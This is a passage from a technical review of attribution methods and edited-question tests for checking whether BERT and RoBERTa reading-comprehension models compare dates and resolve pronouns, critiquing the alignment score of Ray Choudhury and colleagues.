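If the model needs both pieces, then $F = x_1 x_2$. Removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each a score of 1. For integrated gradients with a baseline where both pieces are absent, the gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ along the path. The average of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so each piece scores 1/2.

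If either piece is enough, then $F = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$. Removing one piece leaves $F$ unchanged because the other is still there, so occlusion gives both a score of 0. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, or $1 - \alpha$ along the path, and its average is again 1/2.

| | Model needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
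| Interaction | 1 | −1 |

Occlusion misses redundant evidence. If a passage gives a film's date twice, both mentions can score zero. Integrated gradients gives them credit, but its scores are the same whether the model needs both pieces of evidence or only one.

Shapley values are also 1/2 in every case here, and so are the weights of a linear formula fitted equally to all four combinations. Any method must give this result if its scores add up to the change in the output and it treats interchangeable inputs alike, because the total change is 1 and the two inputs are interchangeable.

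The bottom row of the table comes from a quantity that involves both pieces at once:

$$F(1,1) - F(1,0) - F(0,1) + F(0,0).$$

This interaction measures how much one piece's effect depends on whether the other is present. It is positive if the model needs both pieces, negative if either is enough, and zero if each has the same effect with or without the other.

### Why comparisons need more than word scores

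A comparison needs both values. Suppose one model compares 1932 with 2003, while another has learned that films from before 1950 are usually the earlier ones and films from after 2000 are usually the later ones. Both choose *The Mask of Fu Manchu*. The second model could do so from either date alone, since 1932 points to one film and 2003 rules out the other, but its rule wouldn't work if both films were from the 1930s. Integrated gradients could give half the credit to each date in both models. The interaction between the dates would be positive for the model that compares them and negative for the other. If the models choose at random when they lack the dates they need, the interactions shrink to 0.5 and −0.5 but keep their signs.

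Measuring interactions directly takes many runs, because an input of 128 tokens has 8,128 pairs and each pair needs an extra run with both tokens hidden. The result can also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose two pieces of evidence independently raise the log-odds of an answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 4 each, starting from −2. The interaction in log-odds is zero. In probabilities, the answer goes from 0.12 with neither piece to 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both, so the interaction is about −0.64. Either piece seems to be enough on this scale because a probability cannot rise above 1.

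Archipelago, one of the methods that Ye and colleagues test, measures interactions between words by keeping a few words and masking all the others. They object that in reading comprehension, the remaining text is often nonsense.

Word scores can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting that the model ignored one of the values it compared. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zero for both. For the inputs 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because the smaller number determines the output everywhere along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each number half the credit. They consider it somewhat subjective which result is better. Finding the earlier of two dates also means taking the smaller number, so a method could give "2003" a low score even if the model used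 it. This might not happen with BERT, because language models don't receive years as plain quantities, but a low score on one date is still weak evidence that the model skipped the comparison.

Ye and colleagues describe a case in which high scores were misleading. A model correctly answered "yes" to a question that required checking whether two films were both documentaries. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the word "documentary" in each film's description, which suggests that the model had compared them. But when the researchers replaced one or both words with "romance", the model still answered "yes" every time.

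### Scoring links between words

Pairwise attribution scores the link between two words. This suits reading comprehension because several of the expected steps require linking words, such as "came out" in the question to "2003" in the passage, or "he" to "Barack Obama". A separate score for each word cannot show whether the model linked them.

The best-known methods of this kind use attention weights. Each layer of a network such as BERT has several units called heads, and each head computes a table of these weights. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$, so each row adds up to 1. The smaller standard BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

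A large attention weight shows that a head took a lot of its information from a token, but not what that information was or whether later layers used it, so the weight alone doesn't explain the model's output. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which BERT classified whether two sentences contradicted each other. The separator token, which only marks where a sentence ends, had large attention weights but contributed little to the classification. The largest contributions came from the links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other.

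Hao and colleagues also removed the two heads with the highest attribution scores from each layer, and accuracy fell sharply. Removing heads according to their average attention weights made less difference. These tests used classification tasks, not questions about passages, but the reason for caution about attention weights applies to both.

To get scores that reflect the output, Hao and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the attention weights themselves. The baseline is a table of zeros, in which no token attends to any other, and the path scales the weights up to their real values. For head $h$, the table of scores is

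$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha ,$$

where $A$ holds the weights of all the heads, $A_h$ those of head $h$, and $\odot$ means multiplying the tables entry by entry. A link scores highly if it has a substantial weight and the output is sensitive to it. With 20 points on the path, an input of 128 tokens took about a second on a graphics processor of the time.

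Ye and colleagues saw a problem with this calculation when it scales the attention in all layers at once. Normally, the attention weights in a later layer depend on what the earlier layers computed. If a program sets every layer's weights directly, a change in layer 3 no longer affects the weights in layer 7, and the gradients for layer 3 leave out that part of its influence. Integrated gradients is easier to justify for inputs that can vary independently, such as the words in a sentence, than for attention weights in different layers.

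Their solution is to change one layer at a time. For layer $l$, the scores are

$$\text{Attr}(A_l) = A_l \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_{/l}(D, \alpha A_l)}{\partial A_l}\, d\alpha .$$

$D$ is the question and its passage, and $F_{/l}$ is the model's output when the program sets the weights in layer $l$ and the model computes the rest as usual. The program repeats this for every layer, then adds up the scores for each pair of tokens over all heads and layers. This gives one number for a link, such as the one between "came out" and "2003". In the researchers' tests, these scores predicted how a model would respond to edited inputs more accurately than word scores did.

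Link scores have the same difficulty with the two pieces of evidence. They come from integrated gradients, which can give each of two links half the credit whether the model needs both or either one is enough. The model might also never link the dates directly, and instead connect each of them to "earlier" and combine the results afterwards. In the later layers, the vector at the position of "1932" already contains information from the words around it, so a link to that position may not be a link to the date. Pairwise attribution can show which words a model connected, but finding out how the model used them requires editing the question or passage.

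### Generative models and whole sentences

Without start and end scores, the methods need some other number that measures how strongly a generative model favours the answer it gave. Sun and colleagues use the score of the answer's first token just before the model converts its scores into probabilities. This is simple, but it causes trouble if two candidate answers both begin with "The". Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average over the whole answer instead. If the original answer has $\ell$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$, they compute

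$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x),$$

which falls when a changed input $x$ makes the original answer less likely.

Some companies let users see only the text that their models write. For such models, Monteiro Paes and colleagues generate a new answer after each change to the input and measure how similar it is to the original answer. This is less sensitive than comparing probabilities. If hiding a sentence lowers the probability of an answer from 0.99 to 0.60, the model may well write the same answer, and the sentence would score zero.

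Integrated gradients can't be used on these models because it needs access to the network. Occlusion and similar methods are still possible, but language models often process much longer texts than BERT did, and running a large model once for every word takes a lot of computation. Researchers therefore often score whole sentences instead of single words.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this with a method close to LIME. They remove sentences at random, so that each has an even chance of staying, and compute the probability $p$ that the model would still give its original answer. After repeating this a number of times, they fit the formula

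$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if it isn't. The weight $w_j$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This suits the problem because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences, and it saves a great deal of computing. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while occlusion would have taken 99.

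Removing many sentences at once also helps when sentences are redundant. If two sentences both give a film's date, some runs will lack both, and the fitted formula can credit each sentence. But the formula only adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent a comparison that needs two sentences together.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that cause an answer from sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, the misread sentence should score highly even though nothing in the passage supports the answer. If the model answers from what it learned in training, no sentence should score highly, which would help to detect a language model that answers the question about Hawaii from memory.

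Expected steps often depend on single words, which sentence scores can't distinguish. A high score for the sentence about *The Mask of Fu Manchu* doesn't show whether the model used "1932" or "pre-Code". MExGen, a method by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, scores sentences first and then splits the most important ones into phrases or words to score separately. For a passage of ten sentences with twenty words each, hiding every word in turn would take 200 runs besides the one on the full passage. Hiding each sentence first takes ten runs, and splitting the top two leaves 40 words and eight whole sentences to score, for a total of 58.

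MExGen can score units with plain occlusion or with versions of LIME and SHAP that need less computation. Its LIME version hides only a few units at a time and uses a number of runs proportional to the number of units, for example ten per unit, while standard LIME uses thousands. Its SHAP version hides only units close to the one it is scoring. This could be a weakness for comparison questions, because two sentences that give the same date may be too far apart for the method to hide both at the same time.

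Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, applied MExGen to three language models and found that naming the most important sentence helped a second model predict their behaviour, while naming the most important word hardly helped. But to check the step of interpreting a question, researchers need scores for individual words in the question, such as "earlier", which methods that score only the passage do not provide.

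Scores need careful interpretation when a model writes out its reasoning. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues score one part of a response, they keep everything the model wrote before it. Suppose a model writes that *Blind Shaft* came out in 2003 and *The Mask of Fu Manchu* in 1932, and then names the earlier film. Removing the passage would barely affect that last sentence, because both dates are already in the model's own text, so the passage would seem irrelevant to the answer. To see where the dates came from, one has to score the sentence where the model first wrote them.

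## How do scores and edited questions become a test of one step?

If "earlier" has an attribution score of 0.40, a researcher still has to decide whether that is high enough to conclude that the model compared two dates. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use two tests to decide. The first checks statistically whether the words that a step needs score higher than the other words. The second gives the model an edited version of the question or passage that has a different right answer. They count a case as evidence for the step only if the model passes both tests.

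### Sorting the words

The researchers first divide the tokens into those that the step needs and those that it doesn't. For a comparison question, the needed tokens are its comparing words, such as "earlier" in the question about the two films. For a coreference question, they are the relevant chain of coreferring expressions, such as "Barack Obama" and "He" in the passage about Hawaii.

For comparison questions, this group leaves out some words that the step requires. A reader also needs "1932" and "2003" to tell which film is earlier, but neither date is among the comparing words, so a model can pass this part of the test without using either one.

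The researchers then run a t-test, which measures the gap between two averages against the variation within the groups. It is one-tailed, because only higher scores for the needed words count in the model's favour. In the standard version,

$$t = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{s\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n}}},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average score of the $m$ needed words, $\bar b$ is the average of the $n$ other words, and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. How large $t$ has to be depends on the degrees of freedom, $m + n - 2$.

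Suppose that "earlier" scores 0.40 and five other words score 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20. (These scores are invented.) The five others have an average of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.057, so

$$t = \frac{0.40 - 0.12}{0.057 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/5}} \approx 4.5.$$

With 4 degrees of freedom, any $t$ above 2.13 is significant at the 5% level, so "earlier" passes easily. If it had scored 0.22, it would still have the highest score of the six, but $t$ would be about 1.6 and it would fail. The cutoff score in this example is about 0.25.

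### One word against the rest

As the example shows, one of the groups may contain only a single word, which is a weakness of the method. A single word has no spread, so $s$ comes entirely from the other group. The calculation is still legitimate. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of a person who experiences words and sounds as tastes, uses this kind of t-test to compare that person with a small group of others. The test checks whether the person's score comes from the same distribution as everyone else's. For a comparison question, a significant result therefore means that "earlier" is unusual among the words of this one example.

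It is easier for a word to score unusually high than to score highest, especially in a long text. Suppose "earlier" scores 0.40, one word from a film title scores 0.45, and 98 other words score 0.05 each. Then $t$ for "earlier" is about 8.6, which is very large, even though the title word scored higher.

The test compares averages, which is a problem for coreference chains because they contain several words. Suppose "Barack" and "Obama" each score 0.40, "He" scores 0.02, and twenty other words have the same average and spread as the five above. The chain's average is 0.27 and $t$ is about 2.9, so the result is significant, even though a model that ignored the pronoun did not resolve it.

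The t-test also assumes that the scores are independent, but token scores are not. If BERT splits a rare name into four tokens, all four might score highly for the same reason, and the test would count them as four separate observations. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, and Jordan (2018), in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication*, warns that it makes false positives more likely. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example in which two rats are each measured ten times to test whether they come from a population with an average of 50. Treating the data as twenty independent measurements gives a p-value of 0.00000027, while treating them as two rats gives 0.287, which is not significant. Token scores probably depend on each other less strongly than repeated measurements of one rat, but the t-test formula doesn't show how much to correct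 for the dependence.

### Random groups as a control

Ray Choudhury and colleagues chose the L2 norm based on random splits, which also serve as a control for the t-test. The random groups don't correspond to any reasoning step, so a significant difference between them is a false alarm. With occlusion and the L2 norm, false alarms occurred in roughly 5 to 8% of cases.

A rate near zero is the wrong target for a test at the 5% level, although the researchers describe it as ideal. When they report how often the comparing words score significantly higher, the baseline is this false-alarm rate, not zero.

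The control is less reassuring about dependence between tokens. The real groups keep the pieces of a name together, but a random split scatters them across both groups, where their high scores largely cancel out. To have the same weakness as the real test, the control would have to keep the pieces together too.

*XU-RS* (2026) has a control closer to this. It examines a synthetic medical question whose text includes a test result that decides between two plausible answers. The result is eight tokens long, so the paper compares it with other unbroken runs of eight tokens from the same text. These runs overlap, so they aren't independent of one another either, but they are the same length as the test result and unbroken like it. For coreference, a matching control could use another chain from the same passage, such as the mentions of a different person.

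The same analysis shows how the set-up can produce a high score. Integrated gradients gave the clue 52.59% of the total attribution when the baseline was a version of the prompt without the test result. Every token that was identical in both prompts automatically got zero, so few other tokens could receive any attribution.

### Asking it both ways

The other half of the procedure uses edited questions instead of attribution scores. For a comparison question, the researchers swap the comparing word for its opposite. In the question about the two films, "earlier" becomes "later", and the right answer changes from *The Mask of Fu Manchu* to *Blind Shaft*. The model has to answer both versions correctly.

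Requiring correct answers to both questions matters because a model that ignores "earlier" treats them as the same question. It names the same film both times, so it gets exactly one right and never both. Over many pairs, its accuracy would be 50%, the same as that of a model that guesses. But a model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, since $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$.

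The table gives the expected results for several ways of answering, assuming that every original question asks for the earlier film and that this film is named first in half of the questions.

| How the model answers | Original right | Edited right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the dates as asked | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always names the earlier film | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always names the first title | 50% | 50% | 0% |
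| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| First title for "earlier", second for "later" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model in the second row would look perfect on an ordinary test. The model in the last row is more worrying for this method, because it gets half the pairs right without using the dates.

A score on pairs also needs correcting for luck. If a model compares correctly on a share $p$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, it gets both versions right on a share $p + (1-p)/4$. A score of 70% would then mean that the model compared correctly on 60%.

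To test coreference, one can insert a sentence that changes who a pronoun refers to. Adding "Bruno Mars is a singer" just before "He was born in Hawaii" makes "He" refer to Bruno Mars instead of Barack Obama, which changes the answer to "Who was born in Hawaii?". A model can pass this pair by a shortcut more easily than the film pair. If it picks the name closest to "born", it will answer both versions correctly, with "Barack Obama" for the original and "Bruno Mars" for the edit, without resolving the pronoun. Detecting this shortcut requires another version with a name close to "born" that "he" does not refer to, like the rewritten sentence about Leo Strauss that put "the United States" next to "born".

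Varying the order of the names as well as the comparing word is useful because language models can use the order as a shortcut. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten language models to compare things such as the lengths of two rivers, without a passage. They asked about each pair in twelve ways, using three wordings for the larger, three for the smaller, and both orders of the names. For every model, the order was the strongest shortcut they found. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was about twice as likely to be right when the larger thing was in the position the model favoured. Models also tended to do worse when asked for the smaller thing, though the difference was negligible for the largest Qwen3 model.

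Generative models can answer the same question differently each time, so with only one response per question, some pairs of questions would look like failures or successes by chance. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, collected ten responses to each question in 4,834 pairs of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the wrong answer to the less accurate question, "yes" or "no", was the one the model tended to give on similar questions. Of the 15 leading models tested, GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of flagged pairs (13.49%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had the lowest (0.04%).

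### Other kinds of edits

Ray Choudhury and colleagues' edits are more like contrast sets than they suggest. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make small changes to test questions that typically change the right answer. For DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers and events in a passage, the changes included "later" to "earlier" and "shortest" to "longest". The two methods differ mainly in aim. A contrast set covers whatever skills a dataset was meant to test, while Ray Choudhury and colleagues choose edits to match one step and combine them with attribution scores for the same step.

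Gardner and colleagues also measure consistency, the share of sets in which a model answers every version of a question correctly. On Quoref, a coreference dataset, their model's F1 fell from 70.5 on the original questions to 55.4 on the edited ones, and its consistency was only 29.9%. People's F1 fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so some of the model's drop is due to harder questions. Consistency also depends on the size of the set. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, with independent errors, gets both questions in a pair right 81% of the time and all the questions in a set of twelve right 28% of the time, so consistency scores from sets of different sizes aren't comparable.

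Writing an edit by hand takes one to three minutes for most of these datasets. In *Break, Perturb, Build*, Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) automated this with a program that breaks a question into steps, changes a step, and has a language model write the new question. To flip a comparison, the program swaps "highest" and "lowest". Because there are only two candidates, the new answer is the other one. Crowdworkers judged 88.5% of the flipped questions valid on one dataset and 90.2% on another. About one in ten was therefore faulty, and a wrong answer to a faulty question is no evidence against the model. But two of the kinds of model tested lost 10 to 30 F1 points on flipped comparisons, which is more than that error rate could easily explain.

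Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets. Adding the sentence about Jeff Dean left the right answer unchanged, and the models failed by changing theirs. Swapping "earlier" and "later" changes the right answer, so a model fails by keeping its answer the same. Using both kinds of edit is useful because a model that always changes its answer would do badly on the first, and one that never does would do badly on the second.

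Edits that produce nonsense are harder to interpret. If a researcher deletes the nouns from a question, or reduces it to a few disconnected words, it may no longer have a right answer. It is odd for a model to stay confident then, but there is no correct behaviour to compare it with, except perhaps declining to answer, which many extractive models never learned to do. Ray Choudhury and colleagues' definition of competence requires consistency under changes that would not trouble competent speakers, so it does not cover edits that make a question meaningless. Their own edits leave an ordinary question that a person could answer.

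### The alignment score

The alignment score combines the two halves. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the needed words in case $i$ score significantly higher than the others, and 0 if they don't. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the model answers both the original and the edited version correctly, and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ cases,

$$\text{alignment score} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i c_i .$$

If a model passes the t-test on eight of ten questions, answers seven pairs correctly, and does both on six, its alignment score is 60%.

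However, to get the paper's scores, the researchers presumably divided by the number of pairs answered correctly, which would give six out of seven, or 86%, in the example above. The scores can't be shares of all cases, because a model can't get both versions of a question right more often than it gets the edited version right. BERT-small, a reduced version of BERT, has alignment scores of 83.3% and 86.3%, but its F1 on the edited questions is 29.4 and 45.3.

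The alignment score is informative only alongside the share of pairs the model answered correctly. A model that answered one pair in a hundred correctly could still score 100%. BERT-small passed both halves on at most about 39% of all cases.

### From a high score to a step taken

An extractive model always gives the same answer to the same input. So if the only edit to a comparison question is changing "earlier" to "later" and the answer changes, the answer depended on that word, whatever its attribution score. The edited pair is therefore enough to show whether the model used the comparing word. The t-test adds weaker evidence that the word mattered more than most others, which is relevant because the definition of competence requires a model to rely "predominantly" on relevant information. When a model gets the pair right but fails the t-test, the attribution method may be at fault.

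The test depends more on the scores for coreference. The inserted sentence adds a new name and changes which name is nearest, so a different answer could have several causes. But the averages are also least reliable here, since a high score for a name can hide a low one for the pronoun.

A model can use the comparing word without comparing two dates. The model in the last row of the table picks the first title for "earlier" and the second for "later". It relies heavily on the comparing word and would probably pass the t-test. It answers half the pairs correctly, and if the score covers only those pairs, its alignment could be close to 100%, though it never reads the passage. A rule that old films are "earlier" and recent ones "later" would do even better on films from different eras.

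More versions of each question would rule out some of these explanations. Gardner and colleagues noticed that DROP questions about which of two events happened first tend to follow the order of the passage, so they changed the order of the events in the question, their order in the passage, and the dates themselves. Similarly, swapping the titles breaks a rule based on their order. But no set of edits is complete, and Gardner and colleagues accept that theirs have "only negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a fault but cannot confirm that a model has none. Arcuschin and colleagues similarly treat consistent answers as necessary but insufficient evidence about a model's internal computation.

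A low score on pairs is therefore the more decisive result. A high alignment score is best read as showing only that the test found none of the shortcuts that the edits would have exposed.

### Only the last step

Ray Choudhury and colleagues apply this procedure only to the final step, comparing values or resolving a reference. Testing the linking step on their data would reveal little, because most names look the same in the question and the passage. Interpretation is hard to test alone because an extractive model returns only a span, so the film it picks is the only sign of how it interpreted "earlier". Success at the final step is also indirect evidence for the other two, because a model can't reliably pick the later film unless it has worked out that the question is about release dates and found the right date for each title.

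A failure is harder to attribute to a particular step. For example, a model that always names the earlier film compares the dates correctly but misinterprets "later", and this test counts that as a failure of comparison.

Testing the other steps would take different questions. One of the edits by Geva and colleagues shortens a question by removing a step. For example, the question about the two films could become "When did Blind Shaft come out?" The shortened question should be easier, but on DROP, a RoBERTa model with special parts for counting and arithmetic scored almost 50 F1 points lower on the shortened questions than on the full ones they came from.

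## Do models compare values and resolve references as expected?

Ray Choudhury and colleagues ran both tests on five encoders. Most compared values as expected if they had seen the comparing word in training. All five often failed to resolve a reference once the passage changed slightly. The attribution scores are harder to interpret because integrated gradients and occlusion gave opposite results.

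Four of the encoders were versions of BERT that differ mainly in size: small, medium, base and large. The fifth was RoBERTa-large, which was also trained on different text. The comparison questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions usually draw on more than one Wikipedia passage. The researchers kept only questions with a comparing word, about 23,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. They also cut the passages down to the supporting facts, the two or three sentences marked in the datasets as necessary for the answer, so a model could not fail just by using the wrong passage.

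The coreference questions came from *Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of more than 24,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, many of them film plots. Crowdworkers looked for expressions that refer to the same thing and wrote questions that depend on the connection. For example, one plot introduces Hippolyta and her daughter Diana, and Diana later defies "her mother". The question is who is defied by her daughter. While the workers were writing, a BERT model trained on SQuAD tried to answer each question, and they could submit only the ones it got wrong.

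On the ordinary test questions, RoBERTa-large had an F1 of 92.1 for comparison and 82.1 for coreference. BERT-small had 71.4 and 50.9.

### Swapped words and added sentences

In the comparison questions, Ray Choudhury and colleagues replaced each of six comparing expressions ("earlier", "later", "first", "more recently", "older" and "younger") with an opposite from the same list. For coreference, they wrote 100 edits by hand. In one passage, the composer Górecki mentions having an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the last name of the person with that aunt. The edited passage gives him a nephew named Mike Wazowski and says that "he" had an aunt in Auschwitz, so the right answer becomes "Wazowski". Górecki's name stays in the passage, so a model can't answer both versions correctly by always choosing the most frequent name.

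| F1 | Comparison, original | Comparison, edited | Coreference, original | Coreference, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

The original coreference questions in this table were easier than average. To find the relevant expressions automatically, the researchers chose only from questions whose answer was part of the coreference chain, which made up 55% of the test questions.

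On comparison, every model except BERT-small lost less than seven points. On coreference, RoBERTa-large lost 21 points and the BERT models lost 35 to 43. Some of this drop may be because the edited passages are harder. The researchers did not test people on these passages, but people lost about seven points on the edited Quoref questions by Gardner and colleagues, far less than any of the five models lost on coreference.

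The failures also suggest that the models were favoring the passage's main character rather than picking the nearest name. Picking the nearest name gives the right answer in the edited passage about Górecki, as it did in the Bruno Mars example, but picking the main character does not. Dasigi and colleagues had already found signs of a preference for the main character. The correct answer was the first or most frequent name in the paragraph for 51% of the Quoref questions their BERT model got right, but for only 12% of those it got wrong. The correct answer was the nearest name for 17% of the questions the model got right and 6% of those it got wrong.

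### Why BERT-small did so badly on comparison

BERT-small may have dropped from 68.2 to 45.3 because it tended to ignore the comparing word and name the earlier film or the older person, which is a simpler explanation than the edits confusing it. On the original questions, it gave exactly the right answer 87% of the time if the question contained "earlier", "first" or "older", and 28% of the time otherwise. A model that always ignored the comparing word in this way would get 100% and 0%.

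"Earlier", "first" and "older" were 2.1 times as common in the training data as the other three expressions. If the test questions have the same mix, about 68% of them contain one of these words, and BERT-small should get

$$0.68 \times 87\% + 0.32 \times 28\% \approx 68\%$$

of the original questions right. The edits reverse the mix, because they turn "earlier" and "first" into "later", "older" into "younger", and the rarer expressions into the common ones. Its expected accuracy on the edited questions is therefore

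$$0.32 \times 87\% + 0.68 \times 28\% \approx 47\%.$$

These figures are very close to the reported F1 scores. Ray Choudhury and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it suggests that BERT-small was no worse at edited questions than at original questions that asked for the same thing. It usually gave the same kind of answer regardless of the comparing word. Every pair contains one common expression and one rarer one, so the model probably answered at most about 28% of the pairs correctly.

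### Comparing words the models had not seen

Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested whether the models could also handle new wording by replacing the comparison words with opposites that never appeared in the training questions, and scores fell sharply.

Like scores on pairs, these scores need correcting for luck. On a single question, a guess is right about half the time, so the expected score is $p + (1-p)/2$, where $p$ is the share of questions that the model answers by comparing correctly. Solving for $p$ gives

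$$p = 2 \times \text{score} - 1.$$

The last column is approximate because it treats F1 as accuracy and assumes the model always names one of the two candidates.

| | Edited with a familiar word | Edited with an unfamiliar word | Unfamiliar word, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98.9 | 77.2 | 54% |
| BERT-large | 93.1 | 68.7 | 37% |
| BERT-base | 91.8 | 58.1 | 16% |
| BERT-medium | 96.5 | 64.4 | 29% |
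| BERT-small | 45.3 | 57.1 | 14% |

BERT-small did better with unfamiliar words than with familiar ones. This makes sense if it tended to name the earlier film. That tendency would explain why it scored below 50 when most questions asked for the later film, and unfamiliar words seem to have brought its answers closer to random guessing.

The researchers conclude that the models learned particular words rather than the general idea of comparison. But many of the replacements were strange. "Younger" became "less junior", "more old" or "more grown-up", and "earlier" became "subsequently" or "thereafter". A person might also hesitate over the question "Which film came out thereafter, Blind Shaft or The Mask of Fu Manchu?" "Junior" often refers to rank, so "less junior" is an ambiguous way to ask about age. The researchers report no human scores to show whether competent speakers find these questions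 easy.

Some replacements may also have been wrong. The list replaces "first", and sometimes "earlier", with "less recently". The film that came out less recently is the one that came out first, so the right answer stays the same. If the researchers reversed the answer for every replacement, as their description of the words as antonyms suggests, a model that compared perfectly would be marked wrong on these questions. Such an error in about 22% of the questions would be enough to account for RoBERTa-large's whole drop. The error could also raise a model's score. If a model ignored "less" and responded to "recently", it would choose the later film, which the reversed answer key would count as correct.

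The paper gives a single score for all the replacements, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from odd or faulty questions. But such questions can't easily explain the differences between models, because all five models answered the same ones. RoBERTa-large was 7 points ahead of BERT-base with familiar words and 19 points ahead with unfamiliar ones, so BERT-base, at least, seems to have depended heavily on the words it was trained on.

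*How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?* (Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) gives an example of how much the form of a question can matter. The researchers took questions about birth and death dates from the same two datasets and also tested the steps separately, asking for each date and then whether one came before the other. HGN, a model designed for HotpotQA, found the dates with an F1 of 96.1 but scored only 53.1% on the yes-or-no questions comparing them, hardly better than guessing. After training on questions of this form, it scored 100%. The researchers suspect that it first failed because the form was unfamiliar. A similar experiment with "less junior" would help to show whether the encoders lacked the idea of comparison or only the vocabulary.

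Ray Choudhury and colleagues also tested the models on full paragraphs instead of the supporting facts. With familiar comparing words, this lowered RoBERTa-large's score on the edited questions from 98.9 to 96.4 and BERT-medium's from 96.5 to 86.3. With unfamiliar words, the extra text changed scores by less than three points in either direction. Scores depended much more on the wording of the question than on the length of the passage.

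### Two methods, opposite trends

The alignment score was meant to show whether attribution scores and edited questions agree about a step.

| Alignment score (%) | Comparison, integrated gradients | Comparison, occlusion | Coreference, integrated gradients | Coreference, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 33.8 | 67.0 | 33.3 | 69.7 |
| BERT-large | 34.1 | 65.9 | 12.5 | 58.3 |
| BERT-base | 83.8 | 69.0 | 21.4 | 42.9 |
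| BERT-medium | 82.2 | 42.0 | 81.8 | 36.4 |
| BERT-small | 86.3 | 16.3 | 83.3 | 33.3 |

Integrated gradients suggest that the smaller models rely on the expected words and the larger ones do not, while occlusion suggests roughly the reverse. On value comparison, BERT-small has the highest score in the table by one method and the second lowest by the other.

For comparison questions, the researchers left the names, values and verbs out of both groups of words they compared. In the question about the two films, "earlier" is therefore compared with little more than "which", "film" and "or". For coreference, they left out any word in the passage that also appears in the question. A word-matching shortcut would use these words, so a model could pass even if it relied more on matching words than on the coreference chain. Because of these exclusions, a high alignment score is weaker evidence of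 the expected reasoning than it first appears.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. One is that integrated gradients does not reliably capture what these models do and that occlusion is better at it. The evidence for this is that occlusion gives higher scores to the larger models, which also did better on the edited questions. But this argument is somewhat circular, because it uses an expectation about the models to choose between methods that were supposed to test that expectation.

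Both methods are also doubtful for a less circular reason. The comparing word must have mattered in every comparison pair that a model answered correctly. If the alignment scores cover only those pairs, integrated gradients missed the word in two thirds of RoBERTa-large's pairs and occlusion missed it in five sixths of BERT-small's, so neither method was dependable across all five models.

Their other explanation is that integrated gradients is right and BERT-small does give more weight to the comparing words, but that this is a fault. As evidence, they cite its accuracy, which is 87% with the common expressions and 28% with the others. This gap could mean that the model relies too much on a few frequent words. The same numbers fit the opposite explanation at least as well, because a model that names the earlier film most of the time, whatever the question asks, relies too little on the comparing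 word.

A habit of this kind could also explain the low occlusion score. Suppose, using invented numbers, that BERT-small gives *The Mask of Fu Manchu* a probability of 0.80 when the question contains "earlier", 0.78 when a mask hides that word, and 0.30 when the question contains "later" instead. The model answers both versions correctly, so the word matters. But occlusion gives "earlier" a score of only 0.02, because the model would have named the earlier film anyway. If so, hiding "later" should have a much larger effect than hiding "earlier". Separate alignment scores for the two words would show whether it does.

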